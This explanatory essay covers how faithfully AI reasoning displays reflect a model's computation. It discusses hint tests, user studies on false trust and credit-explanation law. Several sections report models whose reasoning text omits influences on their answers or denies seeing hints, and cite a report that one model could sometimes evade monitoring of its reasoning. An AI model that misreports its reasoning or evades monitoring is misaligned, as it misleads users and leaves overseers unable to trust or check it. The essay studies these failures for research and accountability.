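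Researchers in this field call the rate of agreement "fidelity", but it measures only whether the explanation gives the same answers as the model. Changing only a defendant's race and running both again could expose a difference between them. The model's prediction might change, but an explanation that leaves out race would still give the same answer. The students could not do this. They had a warning that the explanations described correlations and not causes, but most of those who saw no mention of race or gender trusted the model anyway.

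This experiment comes closer to measuring appropriate reliance than the others, because it compares users' trust with the judgment of people who had seen the actual rules. It also provides evidence that explanations can inform, since students whose explanation included race and gender were about as distrustful as those who had seen the model. Whether an explanation informed or misled the students depended on whether it mentioned the facts they cared about.

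The groups were small, with about ten students each. The experiment also included only one model, which the researchers had designed to be unacceptable, so a student who distrusted every model would have given the right answer each time. To measure appropriate reliance fully, the researchers would have needed a second model that deserved trust.

Lakkaraju and Bastani kept six of the law students out of the main experiment and let them question the model through an interactive tool. A student could ask, for example, how the model treated defendants of different races, and receive rules that answered the question. Only one of the six said they would trust the model. Six people are too small a sample to be conclusive, but the result suggests that users are harder to mislead when they can choose what the explanation covers.

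## How language models produce the reasoning they display

Lakkaraju and Bastani could tell which explanations were misleading because they had built the bail model and knew which facts it used. Nobody has a list of the facts that a large language model uses, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training. Users can often read text that the model generated before answering, or something based on that text.

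### One word at a time

A language model is a neural network that takes a text as input and calculates, for each word in its vocabulary, how likely that word is to come next. (The units are really *tokens*, which may be whole words or parts of words.) A program uses the network to answer a question as follows:

1. It runs the network on the question. One run, or *pass*, takes the text through a series of layers of arithmetic.
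2. It picks one of the words that the network rates as likely.
3. It adds this word to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text.
4. It repeats this until the network produces a marker for the end of the answer.

A *reasoning model* works in the same way, but its developers have trained it to generate reasoning text before the answer. Researchers usually call this text the *chain of thought*. It can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, according to OpenAI's guide for software developers.

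Anthropic's *Thinking*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, gives a worked example of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. Dividing 1071 by 462 leaves a remainder of 147, dividing 462 by 147 leaves 21, and dividing 147 by 21 leaves 0, so the answer is 21.

Other pairs of numbers need more or fewer divisions. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is hard to do in a single pass because the number of layers is normally fixed, so the network cannot keep calculating for as long as the problem requires. Once the model has written "147", later passes have that number as input and can divide by it. Theorists have proved that an idealized model allowed to write *t* steps can carry out any calculation that takes *t* steps on a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer.

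### Why this text is not an execution trace

An execution trace of a language model would list the numbers that every layer calculated in every pass. Someone with access to the network can save these numbers, but they would be about as hard to interpret as the latent factors of a film recommender. The reasoning text keeps only one token from each pass. When "147" appears, the network may have done the division or reproduced an example from its training data, and the text would look the same either way.

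The displayed reasoning can also leave out things that affected the answer. The network takes the original question as input in every pass, so a detail of the question can influence the answer without appearing in the reasoning. Training may not correct this. If developers reward a model only for right answers, training favours whatever text leads to them, whether or not that text describes the computation.

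Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list three ways in which reasoning text can be unfaithful:

- The network has in effect settled on an answer before the working begins, and the text rationalizes it.
- The model needs the extra passes to reach its answer, but the words don't correspond to what it computes in them. In the extreme case, the text could be a row of dots and still help.
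- The choice or order of the words carries information that an ordinary reader cannot see.

Models may also come to do more of their work without writing it out. In September, Fortune (2026) covered a report that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, used "recurrent depth", in which computation loops inside the network before the model outputs a word. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. But OpenAI did disclose that Astra can complete a much wider range of tasks without reasoning text than earlier models could.

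### Raw text, summaries and later explanations

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compares how all three reasoning displays affect users, using the same kind of exam problem for each. DeepSeek R1 generated the reasoning text and the answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini summarized the text, and DeepSeek V3 wrote arguments for R1's answers afterwards.

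Raw reasoning text most resembles MYCIN's trace, since both are produced while the program works on the problem. But MYCIN added a rule to its history tree because it had tried that rule, whereas a language model can generate "I have checked the other cases" without having checked them. Reasoning text is also part of the input for everything the model generates afterward, so changing a word of it can change the answer, while editing MYCIN's tree after a consultation would not have changed the advice it had given.

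A second process composes a summary, as it does Rex's explanations, but a summarizer works from the whole reasoning text instead of a few selected clues. In this respect a summary is more like Wallis and Shortliffe's two-link account of kidney stones, except that their program shortened a causal chain its designers could inspect. A language model writing a summary may drop the sentence that mattered most, and if the raw text is hidden, the reader can't tell. Even a perfect summary would lack whatever the reasoning text left out.

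An explanation requested after a language model has answered is more like the reasons that Shmaryahu and her colleagues attached to film recommendations, since in both cases the answer is already fixed. But the film reasons came from separate recommenders, which sometimes found no explanation. With a language model, the same network can produce both the answer and the explanation, and its input may still include its earlier working.

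Whether a model can see its earlier reasoning text depends on the software around it. By default, OpenAI's models from before GPT-5.6 did not carry this text over from one turn of a conversation to the next. If a user asked such a model how it had reached its last answer, it had to reconstruct an explanation from the visible conversation. GPT-5.6 models keep the earlier reasoning text by default, so they can draw on it, but this does not guarantee that they will report it accurately.

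### What current products show

The leading American companies no longer give ordinary customers the raw text. Their documentation describes what software developers receive when they build on the models:

| Model | Available reasoning display | What developers get by default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic, November 2026) | Summary written by a different model | No reasoning, on the newest models |
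| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI, November 2026) | Summary | No reasoning |
| Gemini 3 series (Google, June 2026) | Summary | No reasoning |
| Open-weight models, such as DeepSeek R1 | Raw text | Depends on who runs the model |

Anthropic's documentation is the most explicit, stating that "No display setting returns the raw chain of thought." The Amazon Web Services guide *Differences in thinking across model versions* records that the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning text, while the Claude 4 models returned a summary. Customers still pay for all the hidden text. Google's *Gemini thinking* explains that the price depends on the full thoughts, although the customer receives only the summary.

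Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with a large enough computer can run the model and read everything it generates. This applies to OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, as a user points out in *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, a thread on the company's forum. A company that builds an app on such a model can still show its users only a summary.

Anthropic gives "preventing misuse" as its reason for summarizing the reasoning text. Its reason for leaving out even the summary is that the answer starts to appear sooner. OpenAI gives no reason in its guide for withholding the raw text, but it lists deleting stored reasoning when a customer moves a conversation to another family of models as one of its "safeguards against distillation". Distillation means training one model on the output of another. Davies and Bearman also mention this worry, and add that reasoning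 text sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

Wick wanted to replace the trace because users could not follow it, whereas the AI companies are mainly protecting something, as the recommender companies were when they kept their algorithms secret. Readability may become a reason for them too. In a recent report on an incident involving its AI agents, OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" beside excerpts from the agents' reasoning text, presumably because the originals were so hard to read.

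Several developers shared the raw reasoning text with METR, an outside non-profit that tests AI models, for a risk assessment in early 2026.

### The hint test

The researchers who audited Facebook's adverts controlled one of the inputs and checked whether it appeared in the explanation. The most common test of reasoning text does the same:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
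2. Ask again with an added hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a professor favours C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the option in the hint.
4. Count how many of the reasoning texts in those cases acknowledge that the hint played a part.

Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 questions and the model switches to the hinted option in 200 of them. If the reasoning text acknowledges the hint in 60 of those, the score is 30 percent. The other 800 questions don't count because the hint may have made no difference to the answer, so a text that omitted it could be accurate.

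The score counts all 200 switches as caused by the hint. Because language models usually choose words partly at random, the model might have switched in, say, 20 of those cases without the hint, leaving no influence to acknowledge. If all 60 acknowledgements came from the other 180 cases, a more accurate figure would be 33 percent.

Researchers at Anthropic published early results in 2025, using six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the reasoning text acknowledged the hint in 25 percent of the relevant cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek R1. Texts that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a long and careful-looking argument was no sign of fidelity. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) adds that some texts contained the sentence "I don't see any hints in this question". When reinforcement learning (training by reward) made models exploit hints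 more, the texts acknowledged this less than 2 percent of the time.

### Results from 2026

Those figures describe two models that are now old. Young repeated the test with 498 questions on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered each question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints influenced the answer in 10,276 runs.

The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size did. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, and across all the models it was only 35.5 percent for hints that appealed to consistency.

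The 89.9 percent depends on how the texts were scored, so it doesn't establish that the problem is nearly solved. Another program usually decides whether a text acknowledges the hint or only mentions it in passing. When Young scored the same 10,276 cases with three methods, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For one type of hint, two of the methods agreed hardly more often than chance. Scoring could therefore account for part of the difference between the 2025 and 2026 results.

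Young also searched for keywords indicating acknowledgement, and found them in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. Young interprets this gap as the models suppressing what they had recognized. Some of it may simply arise because answers are shorter and don't usually describe how the model reached them. Either way, a user who saw only the answers would have missed most of the acknowledgements.

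OpenAI uses a more demanding version of the test. A second model reads the reasoning text and judges whether the hint, or some other change, influenced the answer. The score counts both the influences this model detects and the cases in which it correctly finds none, so a model that always reported an influence would score badly. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a set of tests that includes this one.

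Most of the decline came from Astra's shorter reasoning texts, some of which were empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared texts of the same length, the gap shrank considerably but did not disappear. In one set of health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, while the reasoning text gave what looked like an independent argument. Astra's final answers to those questions cited the opinion more often than its predecessor's did, so in this case a reader might have learned more from the answer than from the reasoning.

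OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra could sometimes evade monitoring of its reasoning text when researchers instructed it to.

The other companies' results are hard to compare with these. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic's own audits keep finding some unfaithful reasoning, though less in more powerful models. Google calls the reasoning text of its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, "legible" and "informative" but harder to monitor than that of past models. It does not regularly publish fidelity scores. None of the three companies reports a full set of tests.

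### Testing the rest of the text

The hint test can detect only an influence that the researcher has planted. A model's displayed reasoning could mention every planted hint, such as a professor's opinion, and still never mention that an applicant's postcode influenced the answer. The test also doesn't show whether the rest of the reasoning affected the answer. A text might mention the hint in its first line and then present ten lines of argument that had no effect.

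OpenAI's tests address part of this gap by using mathematical problems with only a few possible solutions. A second model tries to identify, from the reasoning text, which steps the first model took. *Position* (2026) describes another test, in which the researcher changes one of the factors that a text names as decisive and asks the question again. This is the same check as rerunning the loan program with fourteen months in the job.

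A third approach is to alter the reasoning text and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues, whose work Young summarizes, cut reasoning texts short, inserted mistakes and reworded them. In the divisor example, a researcher could change the first remainder from 147 to 154 and let the model continue from there. Since 154 goes into 462 exactly three times, a model that relied on the altered line would answer 154. If it still answers 21, it may have ignored the working, or noticed the mistake and corrected it. The researcher would have to read the continuation to tell which, and might still be unsure.

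Lanham and colleagues found that the text's influence on the answer varied considerably from task to task, so a single fidelity score should not be applied to everything a model does. Rewording the text, unlike inserting mistakes, tests whether the exact wording matters. If performance drops although the meaning stays the same, the wording may have been carrying information that readers could not see.

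A language model's written reasoning may mislead readers even when it strongly influences the answer. Suppose a bank asks a model to assess a loan applicant, and the applicant's postcode makes the model more likely to write unfavourable remarks. The model writes a paragraph about the applicant's short time in their job, then refuses the loan. If a researcher deletes the paragraph, the model might approve the loan, which would show that the paragraph affected the decision. But the paragraph never mentions the postcode, and the researcher would have to change the postcode to discover that it had influenced what the model wrote.

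Developers can train models to do better on any one of these tests, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that the gains may not carry over to the others. For instance, a model trained to acknowledge hints might learn to mention anything in the question that looks like a hint, even if it made no difference to the answer.

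## What displayed reasoning does to users' judgment

The tests of fidelity compare reasoning text with a model's behaviour, without involving users. Most people who read a reasoning display want to know whether to believe the answer. Since 2025, several research groups have tested whether the display helps them decide, usually by showing people a mixture of right and wrong answers, or of sound and faulty reasoning.

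### Answers that users could not check

Palod and colleagues gave high-school graduates eight problems each in mathematics, physics and chemistry from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The researchers expected them to know enough to follow an explanation but not enough to solve most of the problems. An AI had answered the problems and got four of the eight wrong. Participants judged whether each of its answers was correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

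There were five groups of 25. One group saw only the AI's answer. The others saw the answer with either the raw reasoning text, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was correct, or a *two-sided explanation*, which argued both for and against the answer.

The researchers' main measure was "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

false trust = wrong answers judged correct ÷ all answers judged correct

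With the raw text, for example, participants accepted 75 of 100 right answers and 54 of 100 wrong ones. False trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was therefore 54 ÷ 129, or 41.9 percent. Deciding by coin toss would give about 50 percent.

| What users saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted | False trust | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
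| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 57.3% | 47.3% | 53.1% |
| Raw reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 64.5% | 41.9% | 60.5% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 58.5% | 43.6% | 57.5% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 66.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 57.3% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

Accuracy is the share of all judgments that were correct. The figures here come from the paper's appendix and agree with the other columns. The main text gives slightly different figures for some groups, and it gives 60.4 percent for both the raw text and the two-sided explanation.

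The paper concludes that reasoning text and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", and that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The table does not support this. The group that saw only the answer had the highest false trust. People who read the raw text accepted about 15 points more of the right answers than that group did and the same share of the wrong ones, which suggests the text did inform them. People who read summaries also did slightly better than the answer-only group on both right and wrong answers.

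The case against raw text is stronger when it is compared with the two-sided explanation. Both groups judged about 60 percent of the answers correctly, but people with the raw text accepted more answers of both kinds, about seven percentage points more of the right ones and seven more of the wrong ones. The differences cancelled out only because the AI was right exactly half the time. If it had been right nine times out of ten, and people had accepted answers at the same rates, 72 percent of judgments would have been correct with the raw text and 66 percent with the two-sided explanation. A user for whom a wrong answer would be very harmful might still prefer the two-sided explanation.

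Groups of 25 are too small to settle this. The 95 percent confidence interval for accuracy runs from 53.6 to 67.0 percent with the raw text and from 46.1 to 60.1 percent with the answer alone. The paper reports 12 statistical comparisons of people's judgments, all against the two-sided explanation. Only two reached the usual threshold for significance, and neither involved the raw text. A study would need nearly 200 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a seven-point difference in the share of wrong answers accepted, even if each person's judgments were independent.

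It is also unclear why a two-sided explanation would help. In the paper's example, the AI correctly evaluated an integral as π²/4 − 2. The case against the answer lists mistakes someone could make, such as a sign error that would change the −2 to +2, but doesn't show that the AI made any of them. A careful reader might take such a weak objection as a sign that the answer is right, while a nervous one might take it as a warning.

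### More agreement, even when the user knows more

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, studied people who had good reason to overrule the AI. The 752 participants played hiring managers and predicted whether each applicant should be hired, using ten past decisions as a guide. In the first half, they and the AI both had scores for education and experience. In the second half, the participants also had a score for personality fit, which counted more toward the correct decision than either of the others. The researchers told them the AI lacked this score. For each applicant, participants made their own decision, then saw the AI's recommendation and decided again.

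In the second half, participants agreed with the AI 77.3 percent of the time when they saw only its recommendation, 81.3 percent when they also saw the first of its three reasons, and 81.7 percent when they saw all three. Showing three reasons rather than one had no significant effect.

The personality score improved accuracy by 18.2 points without displayed reasoning, 16.2 points with the short display and 15.0 points with the long one. Chen and colleagues conclude that the displays led people to make less use of information that only they had. This is probably right, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Displayed reasoning had already modestly improved accuracy in the first half, so the higher starting point explains part of the difference in gains.

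The displays were also more polished than raw reasoning text. The researchers had a model rewrite the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the long version, they asked for three reasons supporting the decision, written "as if you are figuring things out in the moment". The result was much like one of Rex's reconstructed explanations, but presented as live thought and shown on the screen word by word. Raw text, with its doubts and false starts, might have been less persuasive.

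Khanna, Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern among 257 medical students, who made 3,855 diagnostic decisions with AI advice. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. With effects of this size, explanations improve overall accuracy whenever the AI is right more than about 52 percent of the time.

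Summaries of an AI's reasoning may increase users' trust without improving their performance. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues had 559 people solve ten reasoning problems like those in the American law school admission test. People who saw a summary of the AI's reasoning did no better than those who saw only its answer, but they trusted the AI more and enjoyed the task more. A third group saw the full reasoning text before the answer, whereas the summary appeared alongside the answer, so a difference between those two groups could come from the timing.

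Displayed reasoning can also change how users see a chatbot when there is no answer to check. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people discussed personal problems with a chatbot that showed either no thinking, emotionally supportive thinking, or thinking that emphasized expertise. How much they trusted the chatbot and how empathetic they found it depended on which version they saw.

### Finding mistakes in the reasoning

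A user who reads the reasoning closely might catch a wrong answer by finding the faulty step. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested how well people do this. Each of 800 participants saw a picture and a description of a situation, an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the AI's reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound, and the rest had one planted flaw: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. Participants said whether they saw an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system.

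| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People who noticed a flaw in the reasoning trusted the system less, so the reasoning gave them useful information. Those who missed the flaw gave an average trust rating of 3.12, about the same as the rating from people who read sound reasoning.

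Missing steps were the hardest flaw to notice, perhaps because some readers thought the steps were too obvious to need stating. They may also be the most common flaw. When the researchers had an AI check the reasoning of six models, it found missing steps in roughly 56 to 68 percent of the texts. An attentive reader can at least notice a missing step, but will find no gap in a complete argument that leaves out the real reason.

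Confident wording made people less likely to report an error. They reported one in 40.5 percent of cases when the text used words such as "definitely", compared with 47.0 percent for neutral wording and 50.4 percent for cautious wording, while their trust hardly changed. These averages seem to include texts without errors, so confident wording may also have prevented some false alarms. People probably catch fewer errors in ordinary use than in this experiment, which asked them directly whether there was one.

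Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) report in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* that the layout of the reasoning also affects how well people find errors. They showed 50 people, recruited in university classes, six formats of reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-5, with errors planted in some of the texts. With plain step-by-step reasoning, participants located the planted error 95.5 percent of the time and reported an error in 7.7 percent of the sound texts. When the reasoning began with a plan and then carried it out, they located 57.1 percent of the errors and reported one in 19.2 percent of the sound texts. Yet 13 people preferred the format with a plan, and 11 preferred the plain one. Each percentage is based on few judgments, but the results are a reason not to choose a format by asking users which they like.

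### Whether readers can follow the process

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether readers can tell how a model uses its own reasoning text. The researchers deleted one sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, they counted the deleted sentence as an influence on it. Eighty people then tried to pick the influential sentence from four options and were right 29 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing.

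One question asks which earlier sentence led the model to write "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model began to write "So first, maybe I should find" instead. Most readers would probably choose the earlier sentence that gives the distance, but deleting it made no difference, presumably because the model could still get the distance from the original problem.

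The test is perhaps a little unfair, because changing one sentence may only alter the order of the work without changing the answer. It is still evidence that reading the text is a poor way to learn which parts of it the model relied on.

Readers also seem to be poor judges of whether a display reflects the process. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether the display had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0 percent of the one-sided arguments, which a different model had written afterwards, and for only 56.5 percent of the raw reasoning texts. The same paper cites a 2024 experiment by Manasi Sharma and three co-authors, in which people who saw responses in isolation rated those with unfaithful explanations as trustworthy as those with faithful ones. Chatbot users also normally see one response at a time.

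### The missing experiment

Few studies vary only fidelity. In the exam experiment, the raw texts and the arguments differed in length and style as well as source. The hiring experiment varied the amount of reasoning, and the others varied its errors, tone or format. Sharma's experiment varied fidelity, but its trust ratings do not show whether people accepted the right answers. Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment came close to isolating fidelity, but it was small and tested only one model.

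A better experiment could use loan decisions, as follows:

1. Run a language model on a set of applications, then change one fact at a time and run it again to find out which facts alter each decision. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses a related method, comparing the concepts that most affect a model's answers with those its explanations mention.
2. Write two explanations of each decision, with the same length, structure and tone. The faithful one names a fact that altered the decision, such as the postcode. The unfaithful one names a fact that made no difference, such as the applicant's short time in the job.
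3. Include decisions with good actual reasons as well as decisions with bad ones, and give every group the same mixture of right and wrong decisions.
4. Add a group that sees only the decision and a group that sees a placebic explanation.
5. Ask participants to accept or reject each decision, to predict what the model would decide if one fact changed, and to say whether the bank should use it for future applications.

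The two explanations should match in how they are written, but they should not be made equally convincing. An explanation that mentions the postcode may well be less convincing than one about the applicant's job, and the experiment should keep that difference because it is one way fidelity could help users.

An explanation's fidelity might have little effect on whether people accept a single decision when the model's actual reason is good, since the faithful and unfaithful explanations would both sound reasonable. It should matter more when the actual reason is bad, because only the faithful explanation reveals it. It should matter most for participants' predictions, since a participant who believes the unfaithful explanation about the job will expect an applicant who has been in their job longer to get the loan.

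*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) used AI models instead of human participants in the prediction task. On average, a model's explanations helped five other models predict its behaviour. But about 7 percent of the explanations from the most advanced models, and about 15 percent of those from two small models, led all five to the wrong prediction. It is not yet known whether people would do better with the same explanations.

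## Laws that require stated reasons to be the actual ones

Some laws require explanations to be faithful, even though it is still uncertain how much this helps people judge a decision. The oldest and most detailed of the rules discussed here applies to lenders in the United States.

### Refused credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender that rejects a consumer's application must give the specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. According to *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor".

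In the invented loan case, the bank refused an applicant because of a postcode but gave a new job as the reason. An American bank that did this would break the rule, even if people in new jobs do miss more repayments. When one fact triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that fact.

The reasons must also come from the stage at which the application failed. If an applicant passes an automatic scoring system but an employee then reads the file and refuses the loan, the lender must give reasons based on what the employee reviewed, even if the scoring system had considered the same factors.

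A lender also may not just tick the closest reason on a standard form. Notes to the regulation's sample forms, reposted by CustomsMobile, give the example of a lender that considers references from banks but ignores those from finance companies. Its notice should cite "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

The rule requires the stated reason to be true but requires little detail. A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the notice can say "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The lender must give the actual reason, such as the age of a car in the commentary's example, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. If the lender's decision were based on a MYCIN rule, the applicant would learn one of its conditions but not the rest of the rule or its justification.

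### Finding the reasons in a scorecard

Many lenders use a *scorecard*, which gives points for each fact about an applicant and approves those whose total reaches a pass mark. The commentary lets a lender choose the main reasons for a refusal by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average among either applicants who narrowly passed or all applicants. The reasons are the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below that average. The commentary also accepts other methods that give similar results.

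Here is an invented scorecard with a pass mark of 120:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants | Shortfall against those who just passed | Shortfall against all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in current job | 8 | 24 | 26 | 16 | 18 |
| Time at current address | 12 | 18 | 20 | 6 | 8 |
| Repayment record | 40 | 42 | 56 | 2 | 16 |
| Debts compared with income | 24 | 28 | 30 | 4 | 6 |
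| Savings | 8 | 10 | 14 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 92 | 122 | 146 | 30 | 54 |

If the lender gives two reasons, time in the job comes first under either method. The second reason is time at the address under the first method and repayment record under the second. Both notices accurately report what the lender scored, but the two methods compare the applicant with different people. Listing more reasons would make the notices more alike, though according to the commentary, more than four are unlikely to help.

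The applicant also can't tell from the notice what would have changed the decision. Even with 24 points for time in the job, the average for people who just passed, this applicant would have scored 108 in total and still been refused.

### Why complex models are harder

Each factor on a scorecard adds points regardless of the other factors, but in a more complex model, the effect of one factor can depend on another.

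Suppose a model subtracts 20 points only if an applicant has both a new job and large debts. Changing either fact would restore all 20 points, so measuring the two effects separately and adding them gives 40, twice the actual loss. Now suppose the model subtracts 20 points if the applicant has a new job, large debts or both. For an applicant with both, changing just one makes no difference, so neither seems to matter. The lender can split the 20 points equally or use some other formula, but nothing in the model determines which split is correct.

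A lender might instead take its reasons from a simpler model built to imitate the complex one. This is risky because the commentary allows only factors that the lender's system actually scored. The simpler model could cite facts that the system never used, as Lakkaraju and Bastani's misleading explanations of the bail model did, and giving those as reasons would break the rule.

### Guidance that no longer stands

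In May 2022, the CFPB (2022) announced that lenders owed applicants specific reasons even when they used complex algorithms. According to a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the accompanying circular applied this duty even to models so opaque that the lender itself could not accurately identify the reasons. The lender could not use its choice of model as an excuse. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders using AI could not rely on the reasons listed in the sample forms when those reasons did not fit.

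The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. It gave general reasons, which the law firm Krieg DeVault says included a policy of reissuing lawful guidance only where necessary to reduce the burden of compliance.

The underlying rule still applies, because circulars only interpret the law. The regulation and its commentary contain no exception for complex models. A lender could now more easily argue that an approximate method is good enough, but not that it is exempt from giving reasons.

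In 2026, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* amended the regulation's parts on disparate impact, discouraging applicants and special credit programs, but left the duty to give reasons unchanged. A practice has a *disparate impact* if it is neutral on its face but harms a protected group, as a rule about postcodes might. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) reports that under the new rule, in effect since 21 July, the Act does not cover this kind of harm, and that a lawsuit seeks to overturn the rule. If the rule stands, a lender that refuses people because of their postcode will still have to tell them so, but they will find it harder to challenge the practice under this Act.

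### The Austrian phone contract

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions made about them solely by automated means, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of what the quoted phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

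A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk in an automated assessment. When CK asked for an explanation, the agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit. The Austrian court handling the case saw clear signs that this information did not match the assessment behind the refusal.

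The Court of Justice held that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The agency can't avoid the duty by pointing to the complexity of the calculation. If its actual assessment differed from the score it gave CK, it has to explain how it reached that assessment.

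This excludes a raw execution trace and the kind of reconstruction Wick and Thompson proposed, at least when the reconstruction departs from what the program did. It allows a faithful summary, like Wallis and Shortliffe's two-link account of kidney stones.

The Court suggested that such an explanation could, for example, tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. On the invented scorecard, the lender could tell the applicant that a longer time in the job would not have been enough by itself. In the original loan case, the bank would have to admit that the applicant would have got the loan with a different postcode. This is more useful than the American notice, and it is easier to test because an inspector can rerun the program.

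The Court was less clear about how CK could check the explanation. The Austrian court worried that a company could give false information. An expert it had appointed proposed that Dun & Bradstreet disclose the formula, CK's value for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same method in the six months before and after hers. CK could then have checked whether her score was consistent with the others.

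The Court of Justice of the European Union did not require such a list. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The authority or court may therefore be able to compare the explanation with the calculation when the person affected cannot. Austria could not keep a general rule denying access whenever trade secrets were involved. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the ruling also binds other national courts facing a similar issue.

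### A right that has started on paper

The European Union's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 86* lets a person ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The person must address the request to the *deployer*, the organization that used the system, such as a bank.

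The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit assessment. It applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. The GDPR right covers decisions made solely by automated means, so Article 86 could matter most when an employee makes the final decision after seeing an AI system's output. Its wording is vaguer than the Court's and has no phrase like "actually applied". An account of the "main elements" that left out the postcode would surely fail, but courts have yet to settle how closely the explanation must follow the system's calculation.

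It is hard to tell whether Article 86 applies yet. Most of the Act's remaining provisions took effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the rules for classifying and controlling Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the list of dates in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* does not show it as postponed. The law firm guide *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also gives August as the starting date for everything the amendment did not postpone.

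But Article 86 depends on a system being "high-risk", and the rules that define that term do not apply until December 2027. The amended Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems on the market before that date unless the design changes significantly, and it sets a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. The most natural reading is that Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026 but gives hardly anyone an enforceable right in December 2026. An applicant refused by a bank today would do better to rely on the GDPR.

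### The main parameters of a recommender

The EU's Digital Services Act covers recommendations whether or not they seriously affect anyone. Article 27 requires online platforms that use recommender systems to set out the systems' "main parameters" in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. The duty has applied to platforms generally since February 2024, with an exception for small companies.

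Under Article 27, a video site might have to disclose that it ranks videos mainly by what a user has watched and how long similar users kept watching. It would not have to explain why it recommended a particular video to a particular person, so it could comply and still attach "because you watched X" to a recommendation that had little to do with X. Other consumer laws might apply to the false statement.

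Article 26 of the same Act requires that users be able to get, directly from an advert, meaningful information about the main parameters that determined who would see it. Under this rule, Facebook would find it hard to defend an explanation that mentioned football but left out the rare disease.

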